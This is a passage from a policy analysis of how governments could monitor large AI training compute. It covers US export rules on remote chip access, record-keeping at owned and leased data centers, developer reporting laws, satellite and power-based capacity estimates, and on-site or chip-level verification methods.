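| 3,000 | 1,600 | 53% | 25.3 million | License | License |
| 3,000 | 1,400 | 47% | 22.2 million | No license | License |
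| 700 | 700 | 100% | 11.1 million | License | No license |
| 3,000 | 500 | 17% | 7.9 million | No license | No license |

BIS therefore does not claim that every earlier rental was illegal. A data center that built its business around one Chinese tenant is at risk, but one with a broad mix of customers probably is not.

The lawyers who have commented are mostly unconvinced. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past data center projects "contestable". Legal 500 concludes from the earlier advice that US controls did not stop data centers from providing remote access. Jones Day describes the new rule as closing a gap, which implies that the earlier controls left one. National Law Review is openly sarcastic about the claim that the prohibition has existed since 2023.

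Their criticism seems largely justified. It is reasonable to say that chips bought for a facility with a single Chinese tenant were bought "for" that tenant, but the wording contains no percentage, and BIS had published contrary advice without warning the industry that it no longer applied. A company that relied on that advice would have a good defense, though few will want to test it while they need licenses from BIS.

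If companies report themselves, BIS will learn which Chinese companies rented chips, where, and how many, during three years for which it had no systematic record. The contested reading of the law could discourage companies from reporting, because those that believe they broke no law have little reason to hand over their customer lists.

### First responses

Earlier in November, before the rule came out, Nvidia told data center operators that 51% of their business must come from companies that are not Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. That share matches the 50% test in BIS's reading of the 2023 control but does not satisfy the new threshold. In a data center with more than about 1,550 H100s, the 49% left for Chinese companies would exceed 12 million TPP.

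The immediate problem for data center operators is their existing contracts, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns may not give them the customer information or protection they now need. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to restricted companies from the rest, which would also make the total easier to calculate. It expects the threshold and the method of adding up capacity to be important subjects in the public comments. BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027, and the rule applies in the meantime.

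The US government did not appear united on the rule. BIS (2026) announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual way for an agency to describe its own regulation. WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule at all. Such disagreement could affect enforcement, since BIS has to process the licenses.

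A few days earlier, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If Malaysia carries this out, its government will have information about every large data center in the country, including those that serve American developers. It could use the two figures together to tell which sites are large enough for a frontier training run and how heavily they are being used.

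## Developers that own or lease whole data centers

BIS can learn about foreign data centers because their operators have customers to check and want more American chips. It can't learn in the same way about an American company that trains its own model on its own chips in Memphis, because the company has no customer to identify and doesn't export its chips. A monitor has to get information from the developer, from its suppliers and landlords, or by observing the site from outside.

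### Who holds the records

A developer that runs its own data center keeps nearly all the records a monitor would want and controls the software that produces them, whereas a developer that rents chips cannot edit its provider's bills. Rahman and Tajdari therefore set conditions for using their training classifier on an operator's own machines: the operator must be unable to change the chips' readings, substitute false ones on the way to the monitor, or replace the classifier. Software alone cannot guarantee this, so the chips would need extra security features.

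A few records exist outside the company. The chipmaker knows how many chips it delivered, and the electricity company meters the site, though the meter may miss power from other sources. For example, SpaceXAI, which many sources still call xAI, installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi to power its Colossus 2 data center quickly, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

| Arrangement | Who knows the number of chips | Who knows the electricity use | Who can take readings inside the chips |
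|---|---|---|---|
| Developer owns site and chips | Developer, chip seller | Developer, electricity company | Developer |
| Landlord owns site and chips | Landlord, tenant, chip seller | Landlord, electricity company | Tenant, and landlord if its software runs on the servers |
| Landlord owns site, tenant owns chips | Tenant, chip seller | Landlord, electricity company | Tenant |

#### SpaceXAI and Meta

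The owner of Colossus 2 trains models there and also rents out space. Epoch AI lists the data center's users as SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a programming tool. A monitor could ask both SpaceXAI and Anthropic about Anthropic's share and compare the answers, but only SpaceXAI has the logs for its own Grok models. Outsiders know that SpaceXAI was training Grok 5 there in May 2026 because its parent company, SpaceX, said so in the prospectus that Willison quotes.

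Meta is harder to monitor because its AI lab mostly uses chips that Meta owns, so a monitor usually has no second company to ask. The lab shares Meta's chips with the rest of the business, and Epoch AI notes that the lab does not get all of them. A monitor with an accurate count of Meta's chips would therefore still not know how many were available for a large training run. Meta's staff could provide that information, so legal protection for whistleblowers is more important at Meta than at a company with several outside suppliers.

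#### Google

Google rents computing power to Anthropic and also trains its own Gemini models. Heim and colleagues proposed that the compute provider verify what the developer does. This fails when one company is both, as with Gemini, because the company would be verifying its own identity and activities.

Outsiders can tell little about data centers that developers own or lease. For example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about 15 days at 40% utilization. It lists the user as Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, but marks this as "speculative".

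Google almost certainly keeps records of chip use, since its teams have to share the chips. A law could require its cloud business to log its AI lab's jobs as it would an outside customer's and let an auditor inspect the log. This would cost Google little and make the records comparable with those of other providers, which a regulator needs when a developer uses several.

#### A whole site for one tenant

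In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older data center in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the site's computing capacity at 276,000 H100-equivalents and its power capacity at 340 megawatts. SpaceXAI still owns the chips, so it knows how many there are and can meter their power. Because Anthropic is the only tenant, SpaceXAI also knows whose work uses that power, which is harder to tell at a site with three users.

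Chip-hour alerts would be nearly useless at Colossus 1. At 40% utilization, the site could perform 10^26 operations in about 11 days, so Anthropic would reach that threshold about three times a month even if it trained nothing. Anthropic said it wanted the capacity mainly to raise usage limits for its customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. The article also reports that the site's mixture of chip types made it a poor place to train Grok.

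SpaceXAI would have to look at power patterns or network traffic to tell whether Anthropic had switched to training. A landlord that supplies only the building and electricity, as under Anthropic Direct, would have the same outside signals, but it would not know what chips were inside unless the lease required the tenant to tell it.

### When the landlord is a rival or an investor

SpaceXAI's Grok competes with Anthropic's Claude, so SpaceX would gain if regulators slowed Claude down, but it would lose a great deal of money if Anthropic left. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives the price as about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. By late November, SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen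 (2026) in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. A regulator relying on SpaceX's account of Anthropic's work would have to consider these opposing motives.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has given two reasons the company might take back the computers it leases to Anthropic. He wrote that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, a condition that Fortune (2026) could not find in the formal announcement. Later that month he said SpaceX "might need it back at some point" if computing power became scarce, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. If SpaceX did reclaim the computers, outsiders would have trouble telling which reason was behind the decision.

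The contract would also be a slow way to enforce a safety rule. Either side must give 90 days' notice to end it, and in that time Anthropic could perform 10^26 operations at Colossus 1 about eight times. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and shows that the terms have changed. As SpaceX described the deal in June, either company could have ended it by early November. Anthropic's October prospectus describes two agreements, for which the earliest notice dates are January and March 2027. A government that wanted landlords to suspend tenants quickly would need to give them that power by law.

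Amazon and Google have a different conflict, because they invest in Anthropic and also compete with it. Their investment might make them reluctant to report Anthropic, and they might also favor their own models. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warns of this in its prospectus and lists computing capacity among the things a cloud provider could withhold.

These conflicts are a reason to collect raw records from both landlord and tenant, such as chip counts and daily power use, and let the regulator interpret them. A landlord and a tenant with opposing interests are unlikely to falsify their records in the same way. If the landlord is also a large shareholder in the tenant, matching records are weaker evidence, and an outside auditor would be worth the cost.

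### What developers must report themselves

Several laws place duties directly on the developer, however it obtained its chips. These laws are the main legal source of information about a company that trains in its own data center.

The EU AI Act covers developers that put general-purpose models on the European market. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model and report serious incidents. It must supply technical documents on request, including the compute used, the training time and the energy consumed.

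California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and places its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Applies from | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, risk assessment, incident reports | August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 | European Commission's AI Office |
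| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services receives reports, Attorney General enforces |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services, Attorney General |

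Illinois' SB 315 adds audits, but their value for monitoring compute will depend on which records auditors are allowed to see. An auditor with only the developer's safety documents can check whether the company followed its own procedures. With access to job logs and electricity bills as well, the auditor could also check whether the company counted its largest training runs correctly.

Only the European law makes the developer announce that a model has crossed a threshold. Under the California and New York laws, the developer determines for itself whether it is covered, and the state may first learn of a model when the company publishes a report on it. California partly addresses this by requiring large developers to regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries could cover unreleased models.

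In the two weeks that Europe allows for notification, Colossus 2, with its 1.1 million H100-equivalents, could perform about 5 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilization, roughly as many as the run that produced Grok 4. The two weeks start when a developer knows it will pass the threshold, which should be before training begins, since developers plan runs of this size months ahead. But a regulator would have a hard time proving when the developer knew.

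*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. That would match the threshold in the two American states and shorten the list of companies to check. It would not make the reported figures more accurate, because they would still come from the developers.

The energy figure is probably the most useful item in the European documentation for checking the rest. At 1,000 watts per chip, a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s would use about 70 gigawatt-hours, excluding cooling. A regulator could compare the developer's figure with the electricity company's meter readings, or with the amount of gas that the site's turbines burned.

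### Evidence from satellites, permits and power

Most of what the public knows about owned sites comes from Epoch AI, which combines satellite images with permits, company statements and, at some sites, drone footage. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, large cooling units outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse.

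Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so analysts can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. They count the units, estimate the capacity of each from its size and fans, and subtract an allowance for other sources of heat, such as lighting, to get the site's IT power, the electricity available to the computers. At one building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit, converts to about 212 megawatts.

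If analysts know the number of chips, they can use a more reliable method. They multiply the chips by the power that each chip's server draws, then by 1.14 to cover other equipment. SpaceX's prospectus made this possible for Colossus 2:

| Date | Evidence | Estimated IT power |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Land clearing begins | 0 |
| October 2025 | About 110,000 GB200 chips, 210 megawatts | 239 megawatts |
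| April 2026 | Another 110,000 GB300 chips, 220 megawatts | 490 megawatts |
| June 2026 | At least 220,000 more GB300 chips, over 400 megawatts | 946 megawatts |

The last figure is 830 megawatts of servers times 1.14. Epoch AI checked it against satellite images, which suggested cooling for about 850 megawatts and turbines for about 900. The two separate methods agree within about 10%, which is good evidence for the figure, though the images alone would have given a lower number.

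#### How far off the estimates can be

Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, that gives a range of roughly 680 to 1,320 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the site second in November, behind Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle at 1,037 megawatts. The gap is much smaller than the likely error, so their order is uncertain. Epoch AI's two published estimates of the computing power at Colossus 2, 1.1 million and 1.5 million H100-equivalents, differ by about as much as the error range would suggest.

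Analysts sometimes misread a data center's cooling equipment. Epoch AI first calculated an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook one type of cooling for another. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, but they can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

Permits have gaps too. In April 2026, the civil rights organization NAACP and two environmental law groups sued over the gas turbines for SpaceXAI's sites, alleging that the company was running turbines without permits. They believed there were 33 turbines. Mississippi's environmental regulator later confirmed 46, and Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centers, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May, though SpaceXAI may have added turbines between the counts. If the allegation is true, anyone who searched only the permit files would have underestimated the sites'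 power.

Coverage is the larger problem. Epoch AI estimates that its database includes 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Sites below about 100 megawatts are the hardest to find, and a site half that size could hold enough H100s for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyze satellite images. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis sells its own data center model privately. A government doing this work would have to train its own analysts.

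#### Why capacity does not reveal a training run

Anthropic took over the Colossus 1 cluster from SpaceXAI between May and June 2026. Satellite images from June 15 showed no major change since February except new solar panels. If such images don't show that a different company has taken over 276,000 H100-equivalents, they are unlikely to show when the same company starts training a new model.

Power use is more informative than an image because it changes with the work. But Epoch AI finds that AI data centers typically average 60–80% of their power capacity, and a site can reach that level by training one model, training fifty, or answering questions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports finding no published false-positive rate for detecting training from a site's power use alone. Smaller jobs can't be seen in a large site's total power use. Training BLOOM, an open language model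 from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, or about 0.016% of Colossus 2's 946-megawatt capacity.

A data center's capacity limits how large a training run it can complete, so a regulator can use capacity to decide where to look. It could rule out every site too small to reach a compute threshold in a reasonable time, then ask each remaining owner what it had trained. If a developer with a site as large as Colossus 2 reported no run above 10^26 operations in a year, the regulator would have a good reason to visit.

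### Inspections and built-in checks

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers how countries could check each other's AI data centers. Scher and Thiergart assumed that a well-resourced government might try to cheat, a harder problem than a domestic regulator usually faces. Their main conclusion was that most of the technical methods needed years of research, but that physical access could often take their place.

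| Method | Readiness | What the owner must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Possible now | Regular access to the building |
| Limits on data links between groups of chips | Small changes to existing technology | A rebuilt network and visits to check it |
| Registry of jobs, with some repeated by a verifier | Needs a data center that both sides trust | Sharing code and data with that center |
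| Chips that prove their location | Needs better chip security | New chips, or an extra processor on old ones |
| Secure processor added to each chip | Under two years to design and test one version, by a 2024 estimate | A retrofit, possibly slower chips |
| Meter built into the chip | 18 months to four years of development, then four more to spread | New chips |

#### Checks inside the chip

A monitor could check roughly where a chip is by sending it signals from servers around the world and timing its responses. The chip would sign each response with a secret key stored inside it. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip whose response comes back within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Chips currently protect such keys too weakly for a monitor to trust the responses fully. The method shows only where a chip is, so it would be more useful against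 smuggling than for monitoring a known site in Memphis.

Metering would show how much computing a chip has done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one design that puts about 10,000 security blocks on each chip, each with an allowance of computation that runs down as the chip works. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up about 0.5% of an H100. But they would be spread across the chip, without a single protected boundary around them.

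Another design puts one secure processor between the chip and everything else, inside a sealed case. It could count operations, compare the chip's memory with the job the owner declared, and control which other chips it exchanged data with. The seal is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but a single successful attack would defeat it. Nobody has published how much this design would slow the chip. Scher and Thiergart considered it especially promising because engineers could fit one version to chips companies already own. Seventeen months later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed on-chip metering among the methods that need research, citing the lack of working prototypes.

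The paper argues that the chips need not be tamper-proof. It would be enough for inspectors to be able to detect tampering afterward, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. This standard is considerably easier to engineer, but it still requires someone to visit.

#### Inspectors on site

Colossus 2 has about 440,000 chips. If they sit in Nvidia's standard racks of 72, there are about 6,100 racks, which a small team of inspectors could count in a few days. Cameras could then confirm that no racks left or arrived. The inspectors would know the site's capacity much better than any satellite analyst does, but they would still need to find out what the chips were computing, which is harder.

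Scher and Thiergart suggest that the owner keep a registry of every job, and that inspectors verify enough of it to show that the remaining chip-hours would not be enough for a forbidden training run. Colossus 2, a very large site, provides about 2.4 billion H100-equivalent hours over 90 days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 70 million at 40% utilization. To rule out a run of that size, inspectors would have to verify at least 97% of the hours. Since data centers are commonly idle for more than 3% of the time, inspectors would also need proof of the idle hours, perhaps from power readings. To rule out a run of 10^27 FLOP, verifying about 70% would be enough.

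Rerunning some of the jobs is the strongest check, but the inspectors would need the developer's code and data, and a data center where neither side could steal them. Companies are unlikely to agree to this unless a law or treaty compels them, and two rival governments would struggle to agree on the data center.

The owner could hinder large training runs without seeing any code by limiting the network. It could wire the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still run a model that answers users' questions, because text takes little bandwidth, but the groups could not efficiently train one large model together. A single group of 128 H100s would need more than 60 years to perform 10^26 operations. This setup would suit a site that a tenant had rented to serve customers, as Anthropic said it would mostly do at Colossus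 1. The owner could no longer use the site for large training runs, which would lower what it could charge the next tenant.

Staff can tell inspectors things that instruments don't record. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work well for checking compliance with a wide range of rules, and governments could start them immediately. An engineer at Meta or Google would know whether a large run had taken place, which model came out of it and whether the company had tested it.

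According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic says in its prospectus that it will host "embedded evaluators", outside assessors who work inside the company. If Anthropic gave them access to its internal job logs, these evaluators could compare the logs with the compute it reports for a model. The arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic can end it. Anthropic also rents much of its capacity, so its suppliers already hold some of the same information. An evaluator with access to job logs would provide more new information at Meta or SpaceXAI, where nobody outside the company has those logs.
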